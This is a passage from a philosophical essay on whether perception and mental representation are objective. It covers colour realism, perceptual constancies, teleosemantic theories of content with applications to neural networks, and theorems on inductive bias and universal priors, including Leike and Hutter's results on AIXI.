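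The table strongly supports the moderate claim. Nothing about A, B and C determines whether they should count as one colour, two or three. The reply to *Pragmatic realism* that used beads in a tank works for colour too, because a researcher can hold the lights fixed and change the receptors. In *Gene Therapy for Red–Green Colour Blindness in Adult Primates* (2009), Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues gave adult male squirrel monkeys, which have two types of cone, the gene for a third light-sensitive pigment. The monkeys came to distinguish colours they had previously confused. The lights had not changed, so the new distinctions were due to the monkeys' eyes, but the differences between spectra that the monkeys could now detect had been there all along.

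Metamers don't threaten objective accuracy, because anyone who knows an animal's receptors can work out which lights will match for it. The calculation leaves out what the match is like for the animal, and someone who thinks colour is mainly a matter of experience will say that this is the interesting part.

### Are colours in surfaces after all?

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert defend the objective side in *Color Realism and Color Science* (2003). A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. A tomato reflects different light in sunlight than in lamplight, but its reflectance is the same, and would be the same if nobody were there. Byrne and Hilbert hold that a colour is a type of reflectance, meaning a large set of reflectance profiles. Two surfaces that look alike despite having different profiles share a colour because both profiles belong to the same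 set.

This deals with metamers, but Byrne and Hilbert acknowledge that no physicist would have any reason to group those profiles together if no creatures responded to them in the same way. Pigeons group profiles differently. Byrne and Hilbert think that pigeons and people both perceive properties that surfaces really have, so their perceptions don't contradict each other. On this view, perception can be objectively accurate, but which properties a creature perceives depends on the creature.

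Variation between people is harder for Byrne and Hilbert to explain. People with normal colour vision disagree about which light is pure green, with no trace of blue or yellow. Some choose a wavelength of about 490 nanometres and others go as high as 520. If a chip looks pure green to Ann and slightly bluish to Ben, Byrne and Hilbert think that it can't be both, so at least one viewer is wrong. They accept that there may be no way to find out which. Their position is coherent, but it's odd to believe that a chip has a colour nobody could ever identify.

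Jonathan Cohen avoids this in *The Red and the Real* (2009). He sees no principled reason to side with Ann or with Ben, so he counts both as right. In this light, the chip is pure green for Ann and slightly bluish for Ben. On his view, colours are real, but they are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing conditions. Of the three positions, this one is closest to Vervaeke's use of "transjective", and it seems to fit cases like Ann and Ben's best.

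The usual objection to Cohen's view of colour is that it makes mistakes about colour too difficult. If a colour chip looks green to Ann under a certain lamp, then on his view it is green for her under that lamp at that moment, and she can't be wrong about that. Cohen replies that there are also broader colours, such as being green for normal viewers in daylight, and Ann can be wrong about those. For example, someone who buys a navy jacket under shop lights, thinking it is black, is wrong about its colour for normal viewers in daylight.

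Ann is guaranteed to be right about the narrow colours because her perception of them is partly about her own response. This doesn't establish the strong claim, since it doesn't follow that there is no agent-independent fact. Ben or a researcher can find out that the chip looks pure green to Ann, and their own colour vision makes no difference to whether that's true.

### Burge and the constancies

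The fullest case for objectivity in perception is Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Burge thinks that bees and jumping spiders can represent a world independent of themselves because their senses have constancies, which are capacities to perceive a property as the same although its effect on the senses varies. He opposes a long tradition in philosophy which holds that a creature can represent such a world only if it first has some general grasp of what that independence means, perhaps through language. A bacterium that drifts towards a chemical reacts to what is touching its surface, and Burge doesn't count this as perception.

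Take a bottle 24 centimetres tall. The height *r* of its image at the back of the eye is roughly

$$r = \frac{f h}{d}$$

where *h* is the height of the bottle, *d* its distance and *f* the depth of the eye behind its optical centre, about 17 millimetres. At 60 centimetres the image is 6.8 millimetres high, and at 120 centimetres it is 3.4. A glass 12 centimetres tall and 60 centimetres away also gives an image of 3.4 millimetres. The image alone therefore can't distinguish a far bottle from a near glass.

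The visual system needs something that varies with distance but not with height. One such thing is the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight when both point at the same object. With eyes 6.3 centimetres apart, this angle is about 6 degrees for an object at 60 centimetres and about 3 degrees at 120. From the angle the system can obtain an estimate of distance, $\hat{d}$, and then correct the image for it:

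$$\hat{h} = \frac{r\,\hat{d}}{f}$$

For the near bottle this gives 6.8 × 60 / 17, which is 24 centimetres. For the far bottle it gives 3.4 × 120 / 17, which is also 24, and for the glass it gives 12. The effect of the viewer's position on the image has cancelled out. Real visual systems combine many cues to distance and probably don't do this exact calculation, but they have to solve the same problem.

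Lightness works similarly. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the illumination multiplied by the proportion the surface reflects. White paper that reflects 80 per cent sends back 80 units of light when 100 units fall on it, and a dark card that reflects 10 per cent sends back the same amount when 800 units fall on it, so this amount alone can't distinguish them. Comparing each with a wall beside it that reflects 40 per cent does distinguish them, because the paper sends back twice as much light as its wall and the card only a quarter as much. These ratios don't depend on the illumination, provided that the surface and the wall are equally lit.

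People sometimes misperceive a surface's reflectance. In the 1920s Adhémar Gelb hung a piece of black paper in a dim room and lit it with a hidden spotlight, and it looked white. When an experimenter holds white paper next to it in the beam, the black paper looks much darker, though its reflectance hasn't changed. For Burge, illusions like this one help to show that perceptual states have conditions of accuracy, because psychologists explain them by describing how a process that usually gets reflectance right got it wrong.

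The constancies are good evidence of invariance across viewing conditions, and they make it hard to avoid appealing to objective accuracy. They don't show that the selection of what to represent is objective. A visual system that recovers a bottle's height has still picked out height from the bottle's other properties, and Burge himself allows that a species' needs and activities help determine what it perceives. Nor do the constancies establish agreement between species, since two animals could each have excellent colour constancy but represent entirely different sets of reflectances as constant.

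Even calculating height involves the viewer's body. The system has no built-in unit of length, so it uses the angle between the eyes to calculate distance as a multiple of the gap between them. A bottle's height comes out as a little under four eye-gaps, a body-scaled ratio like Warren's. The unit is relative to the viewer, but the bottle really is that many eye-gaps tall.

### An enactive answer

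Enactivists can accept the facts about constancy but reject Burge's account of them. In *Action in Perception* (2004), Alva Noë argues that seeing something as having a constant size or shape depends on practical knowledge of how its look changes as one moves. Someone who walks towards the bottle expects its image to grow, and at half the distance the image is twice as high. On this account, knowing how the effect of position varies is part of seeing the bottle, so the viewer doesn't have to remove that effect to see the bottle itself.

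Noë's account is plausible, and it explains why people lean and peer when they can't tell how big something is. But it still relies on the bottle's height. The image doubles in size when the distance halves only if the bottle stays the same size. If it were a balloon slowly losing air, the same expectation would be wrong, however skilled the viewer was. The account changes what constancy consists in, but whether a perception is accurate still depends on the object's actual size.

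Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), arguing that basic perception has no content at all. On their view, an animal can respond to the size of a distant object from many positions without any internal state that represents that size. If they are right, Burge has shown that perceivers respond reliably to their surroundings, but questions of accuracy arise only later, with language and shared practices. In the case of Gelb's spotlight, Burge would say that the viewer's visual system misrepresented the black paper as soon as it looked white, while Hutto and Myin would have to say that nothing was false until somebody called it white.

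## What settles the content of an internal state

The dispute over Gelb's black paper is about whether a perceptual state can be false before anyone puts it into words. That depends on how a state gets its content. The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever causes it, so if dogs cause a state, that state means "dog".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the standard objection to the view that a state means whatever triggers it in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the objection with a horse that triggers the "dog" state because the light is poor. We want to call this a mistake, but on this view the state means "dog or horse in poor light", so it represents the horse correctly. The same reasoning would count every other mistake as correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

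Measuring the correlation more carefully makes things worse. Suppose the state *R* occurs a thousand times, 950 times because of a dog and 50 times because of a horse in poor light. Then

$$P(\text{dog} \mid R) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{dog or horse in poor light} \mid R) = 1$$

The disjunction will always do at least as well as "dog", because it includes all the dogs. If the things it covers always trigger the state, and nothing else does, the disjunction matches the state perfectly, so no measure of correlation could rank "dog" higher.

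A theory of content must also choose which link in the causal chain the state represents. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image in the eye, and the image sets off activity in the optic nerve. All of these correlate with the state. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, traces the causes of seeing a table back through the making of its materials to the Big Bang, and asks which of them the brain is supposed to represent.

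Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to the same 1987 book. Horses trigger the state only because dogs do, but dogs would still trigger it if horses didn't, so the state means "dog". Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The poison fits the cell's receptor only because the neurotransmitter does, and not the other way round, yet the receptor has no false belief about the poison. Asymmetric dependency seems to occur in many kinds of imitation, including ones that involve no representation.

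### Function and use

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan turned to biology for a better answer. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection preserved hearts for the pumping that earlier hearts did. Functions therefore allow for failure in a way that correlations don't. Theories that base content on function are called teleosemantic.

Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. By his definition, a state indicates a dog only if a dog is there, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a state can misrepresent, because it can have the function of indicating dogs and fail to perform it.

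He also saw a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the Earth's magnetic field, down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so accurately.

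Millikan looks at whatever uses a representation to settle its content. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. She calls the slapping beaver the producer and the diving beavers the consumers. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumers' response to do its job in the normal way, on the occasions that explain why the response survived. Diving helped ancestral beavers when there was danger, so the slap means danger. A nervous beaver may slap at every rustle and be wrong nine times out of ten, but as long as the tenth dive saves enough lives, the slap still means danger, not "rustle". Within an animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that moves the limbs.

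Many representations come in families, with a rule that maps each member to the condition under which it is true. In the honeybee's waggle dance, a longer run means that nectar is further away, and the angle of the run gives the direction. In a simplified version with one second for each kilometre, a two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical means there is nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The dance is false if the nectar is no longer there, for example because a farmer has mown the field since the dancer left it.

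Mann and Pain use such rules to answer Hutto and Myin, who deny that basic perception has content. They argue that Hutto and Myin overlook the difference between a natural correlation, which either holds or doesn't, and a mapping defined by function. This kind of mapping doesn't require language. It specifies conditions that must hold for its user to succeed, and those conditions can go unmet.

### What the frog's state means

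A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies and other insects, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet if someone rolls one past. Philosophers agree on the biology but have argued for decades about what the internal state that causes the snap represents.

Karen Neander bases the content of the frog's state on its causes. Natural selection can favour a visual system for responding to something only if the system can detect it, and a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value. She concludes that the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". Millikan argues from how the state is used. The snapping system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food in front of them, so she takes the state to mean "frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks the state means roughly "fly", the natural kind that explains why looking like a speck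 and being nutritious occur together. Nicholas Agar includes in the content every property that helps explain why the system was selected.

These proposals disagree about which of the frog's snaps are mistakes. In each hypothetical case in the table, the object has triggered the state. The pale moth did so because of some fault in the frog's eye.

| Proposed content | Lead pellet | Edible beetle, small and dark | Edible moth, small and pale |
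|---|---|---|---|
| small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | correct | correct | mistake |
| frog food (Millikan) | mistake | correct | correct |
| fly (Martínez) | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | mistake | correct | mistake |

According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the many proposals for what settles the content of an internal state is convincing.

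Paul Pietroski's kimu example makes Millikan's answer look odd. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, even though today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer that the kimu see red. She also argues that the contents her theory assigns suit the science of vision, since researchers explain how an animal detects visible features before they explain how it recognizes anything as food.

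The choice between causes and uses also affects how far content depends on the organism. Imagine two species of frog with identical eyes, one that can digest only flies and another that can digest only beetles, living in ponds where both insects are common. On Millikan's account their states differ in content, because each means food for its own species, and being food is a relation between an insect and the animal that digests it. On Neander's account both states mean "small, dark, moving thing", a property we could describe without mentioning frogs if we gave the size in millimetres. Content still partly depends on the organism on her account, since the state represents specks rather than, say, the polarization of light because of how frogs' eyes evolved and how that helped frogs. Both accounts therefore support the moderate transjective claim, but only Millikan's makes the represented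 property itself a relation to the frog.

### Swampman and functions that come from learning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman would greet Davidson's friends and discuss philosophy with them, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content comes from function and function comes from history, then his brain states have no functions and he isn't thinking about anything, which most people find hard to believe.

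Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. Before chemistry, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they weren't imagining a real possibility. David Papineau says instead that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Bence Nanay drops the appeal to history and defines a trait's function by what would contribute to the organism's fitness.

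Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) still makes content depend on history, but the history can be short. Roughly, a behaviour has what Shea calls a stabilized function if it produces an outcome now because it produced that outcome in the past. This function can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or contribution to the system's own persistence. Shea also accepts functions that come from a designer. Swampman's states have no settled content when he steps out of the swamp, but they start to acquire it once he has reached for a few cups, missed some and corrected his aim.

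Shea adds two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, while one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. Second, the system's internal parts must have a relation to the environment that the system can exploit, either a correlation or a structural correspondence, as when distances on a map match distances on the ground. Correlations can therefore still contribute to content, but only if they explain the system's success.

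### Representing as anticipating

Bickhard thinks that history, however short, can't settle the content of an internal state. He borrows from Millikan the case of a lion that suddenly comes into existence, identical to a lion in the zoo. On the historical view, only the zoo lion's heart has a function, even though both hearts do the same thing. In his view, a function that makes no difference to how anything works can't explain anything. Selection also presupposes usefulness, because a new organ has to be useful before natural selection can preserve it for that use.

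Bickhard's alternative defines function by what keeps a system going. A candle flame sustains itself by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but it can't do something different when conditions change. A bacterium can, swimming while the sugar concentration is rising and tumbling when it is falling. Swimming presupposes that the surroundings are of a kind in which swimming will help, which may be false. Bickhard considers this the simplest form of representation. On his account, to represent is to anticipate how an interaction will go, and the anticipation is false if the interaction goes otherwise.

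He distinguishes contact from content. When the frog's eye registers a fly, that contact only sorts the frog's surroundings into one type rather than another. The content is the possibility the frog becomes ready for, that flicking its tongue in a certain direction would lead to eating. A child's representation of a toy block is a larger web of such possibilities: turning it over would bring the back into view, and chewing it would feel a certain way. The web survives if the child drops the block or leaves the room, but not if someone burns the block.

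The main attraction of this view is that an organism can detect its own mistakes. A frog can't check a pellet against the content that its ancestors' history gave its internal state, but it can register that its tongue flick didn't go as expected. Bickhard argues that any theory of representation must allow for this kind of error detection, because learning from error would be impossible without it.

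He is right about learning. But it doesn't follow that the owner of a false representation could always discover the error. A man who dies believing his car is in the garage, an hour after someone stole it, was wrong about the car. Deciding how much the frog anticipates is also a problem. If it anticipates only swallowing, a plastic fly with the right taste and texture would count as a success. If it anticipates nourishment, the plastic fly is a mistake, but the frog can't detect that when it swallows, and by the time it is hungry again it can't tell which meal failed to nourish it.

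### Functions and errors in a trained network

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes large language models as the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything like the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes that seem to give living things their representations. Like Swampman, they lack these processes, but they do have a history of training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. Training also clearly counts as learning from feedback in Shea's sense. The true equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose random weights happened to match those of a trained one.

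The frog's problem also arises in the network that sorts stairs from ramps. Suppose that one number in its activation rises when the picture contains a steep handrail, and that later layers, the consumer, output "stairs" when this number is high. The number represents a steep handrail if its causes determine its content, but stairs if its use does, because responding to handrails reduced the loss only when the picture contained stairs. If someone shows the network an unusually steep ramp with a handrail, the number is accurate on the first reading, and the error occurs in the later layers. On the second reading, the number itself is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the general question, for researchers who study the insides of networks, of whether the content of a list of numbers depends on the network's inputs, its outputs, its training examples or its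 other internal states.

The loss also compares the network's answer with a label rather than with the staircase itself. If the people who labelled the photographs had counted escalators as stairs, calling an escalator "stairs" would have reduced the loss. The network's function would then include detecting escalators, and the content would be "stairs or escalators". If the network called an escalator "stairs", the mistake would be due to the labellers' carelessness and would not count as an error by the network.

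Language models make the gap between loss and truth wider. Suppose that their training text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 40 per cent of the time. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability *p* and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1 - p)$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives "Sydney" a probability *p* of 0.6. A model that gave "Sydney" only 1 per cent, which is more accurate as geography, would have a loss of about 2.77. So the prediction that best fits the text favours a false statement about Australia.

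Philosophers disagree about whether predicting words can give a model's states a function that involves the world at all. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that a state can represent the world only if it can also misrepresent it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that they find it hard to see how word prediction alone could give a state such a function. They think a model could gain one through further training that pushes its answers to match the facts. They also suggest that a model may learn the rules of a game from enough records of play.

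The exception for games may be more important than it looks. A frog's overall function, if it has one, is to survive and reproduce, but its states can still be about flies, because it survives by catching them. Similarly, a model's overall function could be to predict text while some of its states have the function of tracking what the text describes, provided the model predicts by tracking it. Finding out whether a particular model works this way requires experiments on that model.

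On Bickhard's theory, an ordinary network represents nothing. It doesn't maintain itself, and while it sorts photographs for its users, it receives no sign of whether it was right. It does have an error signal during training, but the training program computes that signal rather than the network. A robot that predicted the results of its movements and corrected itself would satisfy more of Bickhard's conditions, though it would still need some stake in its continued operation.

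### Why similar networks may represent different things

Some researchers have found that large networks with different designs increasingly arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching one underlying reality. In a July 2026 reply, Landau and Keren argue that this kind of similarity can't show what the networks' states are about.

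Researchers usually compare networks by asking which inputs each network treats as alike. Suppose the inputs are two photographs of dogs with collars and one of a horse without a collar. One network has learned to respond to dogs, and another to collars. Both treat the dog pictures as alike and the horse as different, so they match perfectly by this measure, even though the contents of their states differ. Landau and Keren say that the comparison inherits the disjunction problem, since it is another measure of how states vary with inputs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that models with similar arrangements may not be sensitive to the same property.

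A defender of the comparison could distinguish these two networks by adding a photograph of a dog with no collar. More varied inputs do rule out more possibilities, so similarity still has some value as evidence, despite Landau and Keren's argument. But some properties go together in every photograph, such as being a dog and sending dog-shaped patterns of light to the camera, so no set of photographs could settle which of those two a state represents.

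Landau and Keren accept a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. They think researchers would need to support anything stronger by identifying which internal states carry content, how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and how the rest of the network uses them. This is good advice. But if content depends on function, and function depends on a task, it may make no sense to ask what a network's states represent apart from any task, a consequence Landau and Keren raise only as a question.

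### Can content that depends on use be objectively accurate?

Most defenders of teleosemantics would say that the content of an internal state is objective. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Peter Godfrey-Smith describes the programme's aim as showing how a physical agent's states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". What nourished a frog's ancestors is a fact about the past, and whether a lead pellet nourishes frogs is a fact about lead and frogs. The frog's needs help determine what its internal state represents, but they can't make the pellet nutritious. Even on Bickhard's theory, where truth is relative to the organism's own activity, a bystander can observe whether the interaction goes as the organism anticipated.

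The argument for the opposite answer starts from the table of snaps. If the biology leaves open whether the state's content is "frog food" or "small, dark, moving thing", there is no fact about whether the frog was wrong to snap at the pellet. Daniel Dennett thinks this indeterminacy is unproblematic, and Karl Bergman, in a more recent defence, compares it to ordinary vagueness. One could also say that the choice depends on what researchers want to explain, since "small, dark, moving thing" helps explain how the frog sees and "frog food" helps explain why snapping evolved. Whether the frog made a mistake would then depend partly on who was asking. This is close to the case that the strong transjective claim requires, in which nothing fixes the distinction before the agent applies it.

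However, the indeterminacy is limited. On all four proposals in the table, the frog is right when it snaps at a fly. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor a fly nor frog food, and on all four proposals that is a mistake. The disputed cases are those where the frog snaps at something that has only some of the properties that normally occur together in a pond. Even then, the frog doesn't decide whether it was right, so the indeterminacy supports the view that there is sometimes no fact about whether a state is accurate, not the view that accuracy depends on the agent.

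## Theorems on what data alone can determine

If every small, dark, moving thing in a pond is a fly, a frog there could never learn from hunting whether it was tracking flies or specks. Several theorems make this kind of difficulty precise. They show that a learner with no preference for one way of describing the data over another can conclude little, even from unlimited data.

### Three birds and eight predicates

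In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property counts equally, two swans have no more properties in common than a swan and an ugly duckling do. He called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling. It implies that an equal count of shared properties cannot explain why a swan seems more like another swan than like an ugly duckling.

Suppose a pond has two swans, Ada and Bea, and an ugly duckling, Dora. A predicate, such as "is white", is what remains of a sentence after we take out the name. We count predicates that are true of exactly the same birds as one. Each predicate is either true or false of each bird, so there can be only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them.

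| Predicate | Ada | Bea | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a fish | no | no | no |
| wears a ring | yes | no | no |
| has a nest | no | yes | no |
| is grey | no | no | yes |
| is white | yes | yes | no |
| is asleep | yes | no | yes |
| is hungry | no | yes | yes |
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |

Ada and Bea are both white and both birds. Ada and Dora are both asleep and both birds, while Bea and Dora are both hungry and both birds. Every pair jointly satisfies exactly two predicates, so by this count Ada is as much like Dora as she is like Bea. The same happens with any finite number of things *n*. A predicate that is true of two of them can be true or false of each of the others, so every pair shares

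$$2^{\,n-2}$$

predicates. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the version with three things, which Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, quotes and examines. Quine (1969) had a similar complaint: any two things belong together to any number of sets, so shared sets can't define similarity.

Someone who thinks being asleep matters less than being white is giving the predicates different weights. The similarity of a pair is then the total weight of the predicates they share. If "is white" has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, Ada and Bea score 6 and the other pairs score 2. Someone who studies how birds sleep might give the 5 to "is asleep" instead, and then Ada and Dora score 6.

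One might try to avoid weights by denying that every predicate picks out a real property. Blumson shows that David Armstrong's well-known proposal of this kind fails. Armstrong accepted "red and square" as a property if "red" and "square" are properties and something is both, but he rejected properties that consist of one property or another. However, "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square". By Armstrong's rules, "red" can't be a property unless it is the same property as "red and square". The same reasoning applies to any two properties of one thing, so each thing would have only one property, and no two different things would share a property.

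Blumson therefore prefers weights, but philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman thinks they reflect what matters to us, while David Lewis thinks they reflect how natural a property is, regardless of anyone's interests. The theorem is compatible with both views, so it refutes objective selection only if the world contains nothing beyond a bare list of predicates. One difficulty for Lewis is that his clearest examples of natural properties, such as charge and mass, don't explain why two swans look alike.

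No actual learner gives every predicate equal weight. The eye's cones, for example, respond to some differences between spectra and miss others. Once a learner has settled on features such as colour and neck length, whether birds form clusters in those features depends on the birds. The theorem therefore concerns the selection of features and doesn't undermine objective accuracy. In Andersen's story the ugly duckling turns out to be a young swan, so anyone who used its colour to predict what it would grow into gave the weight to the wrong feature.

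### Why a learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell drew the consequence for machine learning in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He defined a bias, now usually called an inductive bias, as any reason for choosing one generalization over another besides its fit with the training examples.

Suppose a learner has ten photographs, each of stairs or a ramp, and knows the right answer for eight. Without a bias, it has to consider all $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways of sorting the ten. Only four of these agree with the eight known answers. Two of the four label the ninth photograph stairs and two label it a ramp, so the learner has no reason to guess either way. If it learns the answer for the ninth, two sortings remain, and they disagree about the tenth. Learning more answers never breaks the tie for a photograph whose answer it doesn't know.

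This is a precise counterpart of the regress argument, in which a robot needed a frame before it could search. Mitchell thought that a bias could come from knowledge of the subject, the intended use of what is learned, or a general preference for simple rules. Knowledge of the subject depends on the world and intended use depends on the agent, so the need for a bias doesn't by itself favour either side of the dispute over selection.

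Whether the ninth photograph shows stairs doesn't depend on the learner, and a learner with an unsuitable bias will get it wrong. The tie arises because Mitchell's unbiased learner treats every sorting as possible, including those that follow no pattern. Real photographs are much more regular. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks are biased toward simplicity. This would explain why one kind of network can succeed at many tasks, though the networks still need that bias.

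### Program length and the reference machine

Even a preference for the simplest rule that fits the data is not entirely neutral, as Goodman's best-known example shows. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both this example and the ugly duckling.

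"All emeralds are green" sounds simpler to us than "All emeralds are grue" because our definition of "grue" mentions a date. Suppose another language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

Ray Solomonoff replaced words with computer programs in the 1960s. Choose a universal Turing machine *U*, or universal machine for short, and feed it random bits. The probability that its output begins with the data *x* is

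$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. (The sum leaves out longer programs that only add unread bits to a shorter one.) This is a universal prior. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 12 bits gets 1/4,096, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. When data arrive, the learner discards the programs that disagree with them and predicts with the rest.

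The lengths depend on *U*, the reference machine. If the shortest program for "green" takes 100 bits on one machine and the shortest for "grue" takes 120, the learner favours "green" by $2^{20}$ to one, or about a million to one. On a machine with the lengths reversed, it favours "grue" by the same odds.

There is a limit to how much the choice of machine matters. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on machine *U*. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, the invariance theorem guarantees that

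$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

with a constant *c* that depends on the machines but is the same for every *x*. The reason is that one can write a translator that lets either machine run the other's programs, and the translator needs to be only so long. If *c* is 200 bits, it makes little difference to data whose shortest program takes a million bits. It can make all the difference to data whose shortest program takes 100.

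The choice also matters less as evidence comes in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that a learner using Solomonoff's method on a sequence produced by a fixed program makes a limited number of wrong predictions, and that changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue will give up the idea when they see the first green one after the date. They may then adopt a version of "grue" with a later date, but they can't keep making such mistakes forever.

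Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, infers that changing the machine doesn't change which model counts as most plausible. This is too strong, because changing the machine can swap the ranking of "green" and "grue". The theorem limits only the size of the swap, and that limit may be large compared with the evidence an actual learner has.

For a learner that only predicts, then, the reference machine affects which pattern the learner prefers before there is enough data to tell the patterns apart, but it doesn't affect whether the next emerald is green. The guarantee is also for an ideal learner that nobody can build, since no program can compute $K_U(x)$ for every *x*. People and neural networks have biases that come from their construction and history, and they never see unlimited data.

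### When the learner also acts

The problem is worse for a learner that chooses its actions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, puts a universal prior on all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of reference machine for this prior can permanently ruin AIXI's behaviour.

Their most striking construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any habit that a program could follow, such as always turning left. Now imagine an environment *H* that is just like the ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent keeps turning left, but gives it zero reward for ever once it turns right. The bad machine makes *H* very easy to describe, so the agent starts with the prior

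$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}H + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small number. As long as the agent turns left, *H* and ξ predict exactly the same experiences, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99 per cent sure that turning right would be ruinous. It values turning right at less than 0.01, so it keeps turning left whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if turning right would bring a reward of 1 at every step.

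The invariance theorem does not prevent this. With ε at 0.01, the bad machine needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one, and the agent still never turns right. A dogmatic prior could also make AIXI predict bits less accurately than random guessing, by committing it to a policy that gets only every third bit right.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifespan. The machine reads random bits before each program and uses them to scramble the effects of the agent's actions throughout its life. All the scramblings are equally likely, so no action looks better than any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a Gödel prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

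The choice of universal machine also affects how we would measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different machine from AIXI's, and that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum under some choice of machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective", but "relative" would be more exact, because once someone specifies the machine, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

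However, the agent does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, but never what would happen if it turned right. Similarly, a person convinced that all mushrooms are deadly never eats one, and so never gets evidence against the belief. The prior determines what such an agent investigates, which supports the moderate transjective claim. But the belief about turning right is false in an ordinary environment even though the agent will never find out, and this counts against the strong claim.

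A natural reference machine would avoid all this, if there were one. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for one by letting universal machines simulate each other at random, with short translators more likely than long ones. He wanted to see whether this process would settle into stable probabilities for the machines, but no such probabilities exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone has to choose the standard.

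Exploration helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent can escape the effects of a bad prior by sometimes picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent guaranteed this kind of success must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. If no mistake is irreversible, the problem is milder, and a sufficiently far-sighted agent of this type ends up acting well without added exploration.

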